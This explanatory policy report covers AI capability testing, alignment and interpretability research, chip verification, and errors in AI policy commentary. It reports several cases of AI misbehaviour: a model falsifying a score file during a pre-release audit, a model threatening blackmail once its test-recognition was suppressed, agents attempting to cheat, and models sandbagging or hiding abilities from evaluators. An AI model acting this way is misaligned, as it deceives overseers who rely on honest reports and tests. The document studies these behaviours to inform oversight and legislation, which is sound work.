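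The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, because every model gets the same harness. For a law on dangerous abilities, the higher score would be more useful, since an attacker would use the best software available. "State of the art" could refer to either score. A drafter has to decide whether the law needs a fair comparison between companies or the best estimate of what a model can do.

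Companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, for years to compare models' coding ability, but it had faults of its own. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

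These two faults push the score in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. If a check accepts only solutions close to the original programmer's, a model that has memorized that solution will pass, while one that works out a different correct answer will fail. The benchmark rewards memorization over the skill it was supposed to measure. OpenAI competes on such benchmarks, so it had an interest in which ones stay in use, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

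A law written in 2025 could easily have named SWE-bench Verified as an established test.

### What a clean result proves

If a model does something dangerous once under fair conditions, the model is capable of it. A failure is less conclusive, because the testers may have written poor prompts, run too few attempts, stopped too early or chosen the wrong tasks, or the model may have held back. Someone may also find a way to improve the model after release without retraining it.

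The more reliably a test detects a dangerous ability, the more a clean result should reassure an official. Suppose experts think a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects the ability 60 percent of the time, a model that passes still has a 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 percent, chance of having it, which gives an official good reason to worry. If the test detects it 95 percent of the time, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

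Evaluators can estimate how often testing detects a concealed ability. They train a model to have a known ability and hide it, then see how often testers who don't know what to look for find it. The EU code lists such deliberately built models, called model organisms, among its examples of evaluation methods. The estimate may be too high, because a model trained by evaluators to hide something may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself.

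Some failures are stronger evidence than others that a model lacks a capability. If a model can't complete the easy early steps of a cyberattack after weeks of serious effort by skilled testers, it probably can't complete the whole attack either. If it fails only at the last step, it is probably close to succeeding. A model can score zero in either case, so a report that gives only the final score leaves out the most useful information, which is how far the model got.

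### Legislating now or waiting

The case for waiting to legislate rests partly on a lack of standards. At a hearing on AB 1405 before the Legislature passed it, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Its witness warned that a register of auditors without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the problem it described is real, and the law's own wording allows that suitable standards may not exist. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that scientists also have no established process for reaching a shared view that lawmakers could use.

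Certificates can also create false confidence. If a certificate protects a company from lawsuits, the company will look for the easiest test that earns one. California's SB 813 guards against this by making a passed audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, without letting it settle the case.

At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supported the bill, answered that business couldn't work without audited financial statements. The comparison is only partly apt, because financial auditors check accounts against rules that everyone already uses. But it suggests why waiting may not produce the missing standards for AI, since few people will invest in learning to audit AI if nobody has to buy audits. Illinois and California have also left time to prepare, with their main audit provisions starting in 2028 and 2029.

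Much of a testing law also doesn't depend on which test is best. Illinois prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. The EU code requires signatories to tell the European Commission's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official could notice from those samples that a model passed by doing nothing or that a grader was careless, but couldn't tell from a score alone.

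The objections to legislating early are strongest against a law that names a benchmark and a passing score. SWE-bench Verified went from a standard measure to a discredited one within a couple of years, and a legislature may take that long to amend an act. The objections are much weaker against duties to test, to report the method and to let outsiders check it. But a developer that chooses its own test and threshold can comply with those duties without learning much, so someone outside the company has to be able to reject a bad test.

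### Rewriting one clause

The Illinois act requires a developer's plan to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. An evaluator can't carry out that instruction, because it names no ability, test or result. A version for one of the act's own concerns, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, might read like this:

> Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large frontier developer must have an independent evaluator test whether the model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. Before testing, the evaluator must record which attacker the test assumes, including the attacker's skills, tools and budget. The evaluator must choose 100 different tasks that nobody has published or used to train the model, each of which a human expert has solved and an agent that does nothing fails.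 The evaluator must use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and must have 30 working days to improve its performance on separate practice tasks. The evaluator must give the model one scored run at each task, within the recorded budget, and report every run. If the model gains credit without completing the attack, the evaluator must report this, repair the task and run it again. The evaluator must read the model's recorded reasoning in every failed run and report any sign that it recognised the test. If the model deliberately held back, the evaluator must count the task as completed. The model reaches the threshold if it completes five or more tasks. The result expires after six months.

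A model that reached the threshold would trigger the safeguards that the developer had promised in its published plan.

The threshold of five is meant to catch models that would complete at least 10 percent of such tasks. A model with a true rate of 10 percent would stay below the threshold only about 2 percent of the time, while a model with a true rate of 2 percent would stay below it about 95 percent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 5 percent would reach the threshold more than half the time, and its developer might reasonably object that the model had been misclassified.

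More tasks would reduce both errors. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 29, a model with a true rate of 10 percent would be missed about 2 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 5 percent would be flagged about 3 percent of the time. But somebody would have to write 400 realistic hacking tasks, have experts solve them, keep them secret, and replace them as they leaked. An evaluator can tell a legislature what each option costs and how often it will be wrong. Choosing the 10 percent figure, and deciding whether missing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a harmless one, are political decisions.

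The clause still has gaps. Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects what determines its behaviour. A model could also pass because the evaluator assumed too weak an attacker in step 1, so the developer should publish that assumption with the result so that security specialists can dispute it. The clause also covers only one ability. Biological weapons would need a different test, probably with human volunteers, and before testing whether a model can evade its developer's control, an evaluator would have to establish what a valid test looks like.

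## How can a policy analyst tell how mature alignment research is?

Tests can reveal a fault in a model, but many proposals also depend on what people can do about it. Drafters who let officials inspect a model assume that someone can learn from its internal workings what it is likely to do. Drafters who order a developer to correct a model assume that retraining removes the fault, but sometimes it only makes the fault harder to see. Drafters who require developers to show that a model is safe assume that a method for doing so exists. Without one, developers can comply only on paper, and drafters who don't know about an existing method will ask for too little.

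### What current methods do

Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to make a model behave as intended. Training with examples or rewards changes how often the model behaves in a certain way, mostly in situations that resemble those in training.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when someone interrupted its work. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 100 role-play scenarios in which it had hidden instructions to mislead the user. Its average deception score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 to 0.05. This is a large improvement, but a low score on 100 scenarios can't guarantee honesty in the millions of situations that users create.

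Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer. Interpretability methods can show that a model holds a piece of information. If researchers change that information and the answer changes too, they can show that the model uses it. These methods can't yet produce a complete list of what a model is doing, so they can't rule out a harmful plan.

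### Questions for any method

An analyst who can't follow the mathematics of a paper can still ask how its authors tested the method.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the model? | A few billion weights | A model that a company sells |
| Who showed that it works? | The developer, on its own model | People with nothing to gain from the result |
| Have outsiders replicated it? | The code is public | Several groups have, and they report what failed |
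| Did anyone test it against resistance? | Only with ordinary users and models | With skilled attackers, or a model trained to hide its behaviour |
| Has it affected a release? | It appears in a research paper | A developer delayed or changed a model because of it |

### An interpretability method: the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a way of translating a model's internal activity into words. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in those numbers at one layer would affect the score of every word in the model's vocabulary, at that point in the text or later. The effect varies with the text, so they average it over 1,000 texts. Applying these averages to a new text gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to say, whether or not it ever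 says them.

In one test the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the pattern helped produce the answer.

The method does well on model size, because most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. However, its readouts are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the layers, and they capture only concepts that fit into a single token.

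Anthropic developed both the method and the model, but it invited comments from outsiders, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor. Nanda and two junior researchers rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They replicated the core claims, though some effects were weaker. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because they made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable than Anthropic's model. Since then, Hugging Face's *J-Space* has reproduced a small example on an open model, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has extended the technique to models that process images and video. This later work shows that researchers find the method useful, but it doesn't show how often the method is wrong.

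Nanda also judged each of the paper's claims separately, as non-specialists should when citing research. He was convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the lens reads it better than an older technique. He was only somewhat convinced that the lens would help in safety audits. He gave no strong opinion on whether this memory resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies human consciousness. A policy on audits depends on the claim about audits, which has less support than the claim about memory.

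Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One model wrote subtly sabotaged code, and the lens's readout included "secretly" and "fraud" even when the code looked normal. But Nanda warned that this kind of training can leave a model overly focused on a narrow subject, so the lens may work less well on ordinary models. A harder test would use a model trained to keep its plans out of the readout.

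The lens has had some use on released models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false numbers. Anthropic doesn't claim that the readout influenced the decision to release the model.

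Anthropic is optimistic about the lens's "ability to catch safety issues" that other monitoring might miss. Nanda expects many false alarms and says he wouldn't be surprised if the lens failed to help in any given investigation. He sees it as a way to suggest explanations that investigators must then confirm by other means. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Anthropic calls the lens imperfect and Nanda thinks it is good enough to try on Google's Gemini models.

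### An alignment method: automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using AI agents to do alignment research. For each of ten failures, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts, continuing for up to 48 hours.

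The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed 0.3 of a gap of 0.6, or 50 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. With two benchmarks, closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent. Making no progress on one gives zero.

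The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases they also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents developed these methods on models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but leading commercial models are much larger than that.

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment closer to real conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65 percent, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so 65 percent may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic released the model from its usual training,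 so the release did not depend on this method.

Anthropic's summary reported that Claude "outscored" 28 human safety researchers. Its chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure averages six researchers' proposals. The summary also says Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human closed roughly two thirds of the gap. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues themselves say this is not a direct comparison.

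According to the summary, the agents also improved the models "without degrading capabilities". In the appendix, however, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check used only 200 prompts for this skill, so it could reject a method only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. A 10-point drop means 20 more failures in 200 prompts, which many customers would notice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out only a collapse in capabilities.

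The evidence on resistance is mixed. The benchmarks included jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's refusals), and the researchers also ran simulated conversations in which an AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the main experiments, that system was another Claude model, which also judged the answers, so it could share blind spots with the agents. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a large part of how companies train their models. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of the agents' 1,601 runs, but none of the reported methods came from these attempts.

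Outsiders can try to replicate the work, because Anthropic has published the software. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already reported in *A3* (March 2026) that an AI agent could reduce several safety failures, but their work came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, so it is not independent confirmation. Anthropic also has a reason to hope the approach works. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), it explained that its models now contribute to developing their successors and asked how alignment research could keep up.

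Anthropic describes the August results as "early positive signals" that this kind of training could become practical soon. That is fair for failures that a benchmark can measure. The case is much weaker for failures that have no benchmark, because the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that automated research could be dangerous on tasks where humans can't reliably judge the results.

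### Errors in both directions

A model's refusals do not prove that it is aligned, though people often treat them as proof. A model that refused every request would be useless, yet it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. A model can also refuse a plainly worded request and comply when someone rewords it. Refusals are weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. When auditors gave Claude Opus 4.6 an ordinary task with nothing to refuse, it falsified the score.

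Good behaviour on a test can also mislead if the model has recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a staged scenario designed to tempt it, but its readout contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Nanda cautioned that switching them off may also have changed what the model wrote as it reasoned, so the experiment doesn't settle why its behaviour changed.

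The opposite mistake is to dismiss a method because it is incomplete. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded conversations contain deception, and a tool flags 8 of them along with 5 percent of the honest ones. Only 8 of its roughly 58 alarms are correct, so an alarm is far from proof of deception. But an auditor can read the flagged conversations instead of all 1,000 and find most of the deceptive ones. The tool still misses two, so the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that a conversation is honest.

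Imperfect methods can also support one another. If an internal readout, a behavioural test and a review of the model's written reasoning all point to the same problem, an auditor has much better evidence than any one of them provides, as long as the methods don't share a weakness.

### Finding consensus

AI research has few equivalents of the clinical guidelines that doctors consult to find out whether a treatment works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest. It warns, for example, that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. But the report's main purpose is to synthesise evidence. Bommasani distinguishes this from forming a consensus, in which scientists meet to work out what they can agree on. He notes that the 2025 edition selected its sources by judgement and did not require peer review.

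Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to take on the job. He suggests a standing working group, a track for papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence, and debates, with researchers surveyed before and after the conference. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors discuss disagreements instead of voting on them and use standard phrases to say how likely something is. Governments edit the panel's summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence.

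Some researchers would object that policy is not the conference's business, or that the field is too divided. Bommasani answers that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. In the 2025 safety report, for instance, experts broadly agreed that the danger of openly releasing a model should be judged by how much it adds to existing dangers, but disagreed about the amount. Industry influence is a harder problem, because AI companies provide much of the conference's funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

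A consensus process can also leave out the outcomes that worry policymakers most. Critics of the climate panel say that its search for agreement favours expected outcomes over extreme ones, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus report may cover a catastrophe only briefly because the experts couldn't agree on how likely it is, so an analyst shouldn't take brief coverage as reassurance.

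Until a formal process exists, a non-specialist can look for points that people with competing interests accept. An analyst might write: "As of late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree that reading a model's internal activity can suggest what to investigate but misses things." That would support a law giving auditors access to a model's internal activity, but not one that accepted finding no warning signs in that activity as proof of safety.

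## What security and cryptography does verification research require?

Verification research looks for ways one party (the prover) can show another (the verifier) that it is following a rule without revealing anything else. A developer that lets an auditor read its model's internal activity can choose the auditor and set the terms, but rival governments can't. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would want proof that the other was keeping to the limit, but neither would let the other's engineers see its weights, data or code.

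Inspectors visiting a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). They might also learn secrets during the visit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to give away some of a developer's methods.

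Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a country would have to prove: that its models came from the training it declared; that those models have the properties the rule requires, such as a low score on a weapons test; that its known data centres did no undeclared work; and that it has no hidden data centres. Cryptography and secure hardware help mostly with the first three. Finding hidden data centres depends more on satellites, informants and intelligence agencies.

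### Choosing the attacker

A system is secure only against particular attackers. A threat model states who they are, what they want and what they can do. The most widely used one in AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how a company could stop others from stealing its models. The report lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force, and sorts attackers into five categories, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations.

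RAND consulted 32 experts and scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for its feasibility for each category of attacker. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category. A defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose category of attacker scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest categories and higher for a stronger one, so only SL4 or SL5 calls for defences against them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against crime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 as protection against state hackers who have made the company their priority target.

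An analyst can't apply these levels directly to verification. A data centre's owner wants defences against theft to work, but in verification the owner may be the attacker. It then has the chips in its own building, can take as long as it likes, and may have its government's help. RAND mostly assumes the attackers are foreign spies working in secret, and warns that companies will find their weights much harder to protect where intelligence services use state power at home.

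A proposal's usefulness can therefore depend on which attacker it has to stop. A check that makes chip smuggling slower and more expensive helps enforce export controls, even if a few smugglers get past it. The same check would be nearly worthless in a treaty if the other government were able and willing to pay to defeat it.

### What a chip can show about itself

Most hardware proposals start from a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. Every later check depends on the hardware root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds the key and checks the first software to run.

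Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its hardware and the software it is running. In Nvidia's version, software on the server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them. The server sends the signed measurements to Nvidia, which compares them with the values it expects from untampered chips and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass means the chip is genuine and its built-in software is unaltered and up to date, but it does not show what the customer is training.

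A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on and keeps out even the machine's owner. If the chip also attests to which program ran inside, a developer could load its weights and a tester could load secret questions, and the program could release only the score, so neither would see the other's data. Nvidia sells features of this kind as Confidential Computing.

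Protection against physical interference comes in two forms. Tamper-evident equipment shows that someone has opened it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-resistant equipment is hard to open or alter, and some devices erase their keys when they detect an attempt. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, puts its surveillance cameras in tamper-indicating containers. This works because inspectors return to check them. If nobody will visit a chip after its sale, a broken seal is no use, so the chip has to be tamper-resistant.

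Researchers have publicly defeated some commercial hardware protections, so a product's label doesn't show that it would withstand a determined owner. A government may also distrust the manufacturer. US officials enforcing export rules can accept Nvidia's signature, but China would have little reason to accept it as proof that the United States was keeping a treaty, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese company's chips. Baker and colleagues list how to check a finished chip against its published design among the unsolved research problems.

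### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust the chip. It lets someone prove mathematically, without revealing the inputs, that a calculation was done correctly. A developer could prove that a particular model gave a particular answer to a test question while keeping the weights secret. The verifier can check the proof quickly.

Most of the computing goes into producing the proof, which often takes thousands of times as much as the calculation itself, or more. In the earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 chips needed 33 days to perform 10^26 operations. If proving the run took 1,000 times as long, the same cluster would need about 90 years. Proofs about single answers from smaller models are far more practical than proofs about the training of a frontier model.

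Repeating only some of the work takes less computation. Suppose a developer divides its training run into 10,000 segments and saves a copy of the model at the end of each. It gives the verifier a hash of every copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the copy changes, so the developer can't later swap in a different copy without being caught. The verifier picks segments at random. A computer cluster secured by both sides then reruns those segments from the saved copies and compares the results with the developer's.

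A verifier who repeats 300 randomly chosen segments, or 3 percent of the run, has about a 95 percent chance of catching a developer who lied about 1 percent of the segments. The chance that all 300 checks miss the lie is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

Engineers still have problems to solve before anyone could rely on repeat runs. Chips running the same program can produce slightly different numbers, so a mismatch doesn't always mean cheating, and a verifier that tolerates small differences leaves some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues also want tests that detect code and data a cheater has designed to pass the repeat run.

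Repeating declared work can't reveal undeclared work, so Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing a data centre did in total. Suppose a developer declares the 33-day run described earlier, in which 10,000 chips did 10^25 operations at 35 percent utilisation. If a well-run cluster could reach 50 percent, the chips could have done about 4 × 10^24 more operations in that time. The owner may have run them inefficiently, or may have trained a second model. To tell which, engineers would have to predict how much power the declared run should use, which they can't yet do reliably.

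### Where is the chip?

Location verification is much closer to practical use. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond going each way:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 300 km

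Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a chip that replies over fibre within 2 milliseconds is at most about 200 km away. It is probably nearer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 1 of the 2 milliseconds, the limit would fall to about 100 km. A verifier should subtract that time only if it is sure the chip can't sign faster.

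Whether 300 km is precise enough depends on where the landmark is. If it is in Kuala Lumpur, a 2-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is well over 1,000 km away. If it is in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, the same reply doesn't rule out mainland China, and the verifier would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Georgetown's CSET puts the accuracy of the method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

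A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a busy network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that cheaters could add delay to hide a chip's location, or use unusually fast private cables to make it seem closer than it is. Fast cables fool only a verifier that converts delay into distance using ordinary internet speeds. If signals usually cover 100 km per millisecond, including detours, a 20-millisecond round trip suggests that the chip is 1,000 km away, but with a direct fibre cable it could be 2,000 km away. A verifier that uses the speed of light avoids this mistake but has to accept a much larger search area.

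A fast reply shows that the chip's key is nearby. This proves the chip itself is nearby only if nobody has copied the key. A fast reply doesn't show who is renting the chip or what the chip is computing. A cheater who controls a landmark server can also report false reply times.

Chips can't reply until someone installs and connects them. This is a serious gap because smuggling typically happens in transit, through third-country shell companies that then disappear, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A register of chips would help, especially if it set a date by which each chip had to report. Officials would then know whom to ask about a missing chip, though not where it was.

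Inspection visits can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped servers to China and set up non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to count. A test that switched on a sample of the machines and checked attestations from their chips would have been much harder to fake.

Another option is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had sold a tenth of its chips, 29 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of including a missing one.

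### What exists in late 2026

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for an international agreement. They designed each layer to work largely independently of the others, so that a cheater would have to defeat several.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What a chip ran | Rivals may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
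| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether chips did more than their owner declared | Needs a separate cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
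| National intelligence | Any of these, including hidden sites | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the hardware layers mostly can't. Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to get around the hardware layers until research has made substantial progress, and some of the devices exist only as designs. One is the flexible hardware-enabled mechanism, a programmable device that would attach to a chip and block prohibited work. According to a report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, hardware controls are possible in principle but perhaps several years from use.

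*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of tracking chips and enforcing agreements, but it assesses only their technical feasibility, leaving out law, commerce and sovereignty. A government might still refuse to let anyone install equipment that the paper rates highly.

Location checks are the most developed. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and Nvidia is developing its own version based on signal delay. Nvidia's existing software, Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as an opt-in service for monitoring chip health. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, so that customers could verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits.

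Nvidia says the tool already covers over 100,000 chips, but the US government approved more than 879,000 for China alone in six months. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, didn't list the chips covered and didn't explain what would happen to customers who refused. Attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool can monitor H100s and H200s, which are worth smuggling, but can't verify their identity. According to Nvidia's technical description, the tool also groups chips by "compute zones" that customers enrol, which is a weaker basis for an audit than a measured location.

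Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the act and two related bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to keep the act in the final package, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

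Accounts of what the act would require differ. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for "mechanisms that implement location verification". A Korean-language report by ZDNet Korea (2026) described the committee's version as stopping short of requiring tracking technology, and Eastland describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. An inventory list may depend on the honesty of the customer who keeps it, while a signed and timed reply depends on the chip and the network. An analyst has to read the final text before judging how strong the evidence required by the law would be.

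### Cost, distrust and misuse

Chip companies have objected that tracking is untested and may not be feasible. The cost estimates are low. Avellar and Grunewald give figures of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. If chips sell for $25,000 each, $12.5 million is the price of 500 chips. The estimates come from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the institute where Grunewald works, and they don't include the cost of investigating suspicious replies. But a former Intel engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also thought the software would take little work, and Nvidia has since undermined the objection by promoting its own tracking tool.

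In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed an American server seller with a base in Malaysia, who said November's new export rules were adding a layer of compliance for honest buyers who had already passed background checks. He was still willing to install Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get approval. A technical check could replace some of the paperwork for buyers like his.

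Foreign buyers may fear that a chip able to report its location can also spy on them or shut down on Washington's orders. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, points out that the bill doesn't require a kill switch. Nvidia's software can't disable a chip, and its code is public. This is reassuring about the present software but less so about the future, because a law that doesn't require a kill switch may not forbid one, and a buyer who reads the public code still can't see everything inside the chip. The fear isn't baseless, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would restrict their own operation in a prohibited country.

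Governments could misuse verification as well. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exempt most universities and small companies. They would also require several parties to approve any action that disables equipment. Such limits depend on the institutions that apply them. A government that can monitor large projects may later want to monitor smaller ones, and cryptography can't prevent a legislature from lowering the threshold.

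### Which questions need an engineer

A policy researcher can judge much of a verification proposal with basic arithmetic and a clear idea of the attacker, but answering other questions takes someone who has designed secure hardware or tried to break it.

| Claim in a proposal | What a policy researcher can check | What a hardware security engineer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is in Malaysia | The delay, the nearest borders, who runs the landmarks | Whether someone could copy the chip's key |
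| The chip is running approved software | Which chips support attestation, and who checks the result | Whether altered software could report false measurements |
| The enclosure is tamper-proof | Who will inspect it, and what happens if it is damaged | How long a skilled laboratory would need to open it unnoticed |
| The training run stayed under the limit | Whether the rule counts the right operations, and how many segments to repeat | Whether small mismatches are innocent, and whether meters could miss hidden work |

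An engineer's opinion may not settle the right-hand column. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about the strongest, especially on physical break-ins, supply chains and bribery. RAND found that even some senior security experts didn't know about certain tools or thought them infeasible. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The people who know the most about such attacks often can't publish, so proposals that rely on public research tend to underestimate the attacker.

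Hiring more cryptographers would therefore fill only part of the skills gap. The field also needs people who attack hardware for a living and are free to report whether they succeeded. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and red teaming, in which attackers try to defeat a system, through companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest. A policy researcher could draft the terms of the test: which country or smuggler the attackers simulate, how long they may keep the chip, how much they may spend, and what result would stop a government from relying on the chip.

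## Which technical mistakes recur in AI policy commentary?

Most people who comment on AI policy get their numbers from other people, who copied them from a technical document. Along the way, someone may drop a condition, change a unit or compare the number with something that isn't equivalent. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens across AI policy commentary. The evidence is mostly individual cases that somebody noticed, plus a few counts of particular mistakes, so it shows what kinds of mistakes commentators make more clearly than how often they make them.

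### DeepSeek's "$6 million"

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplied the hours the company's H800 chips had run by $2, an assumed price for renting one chip for an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
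| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

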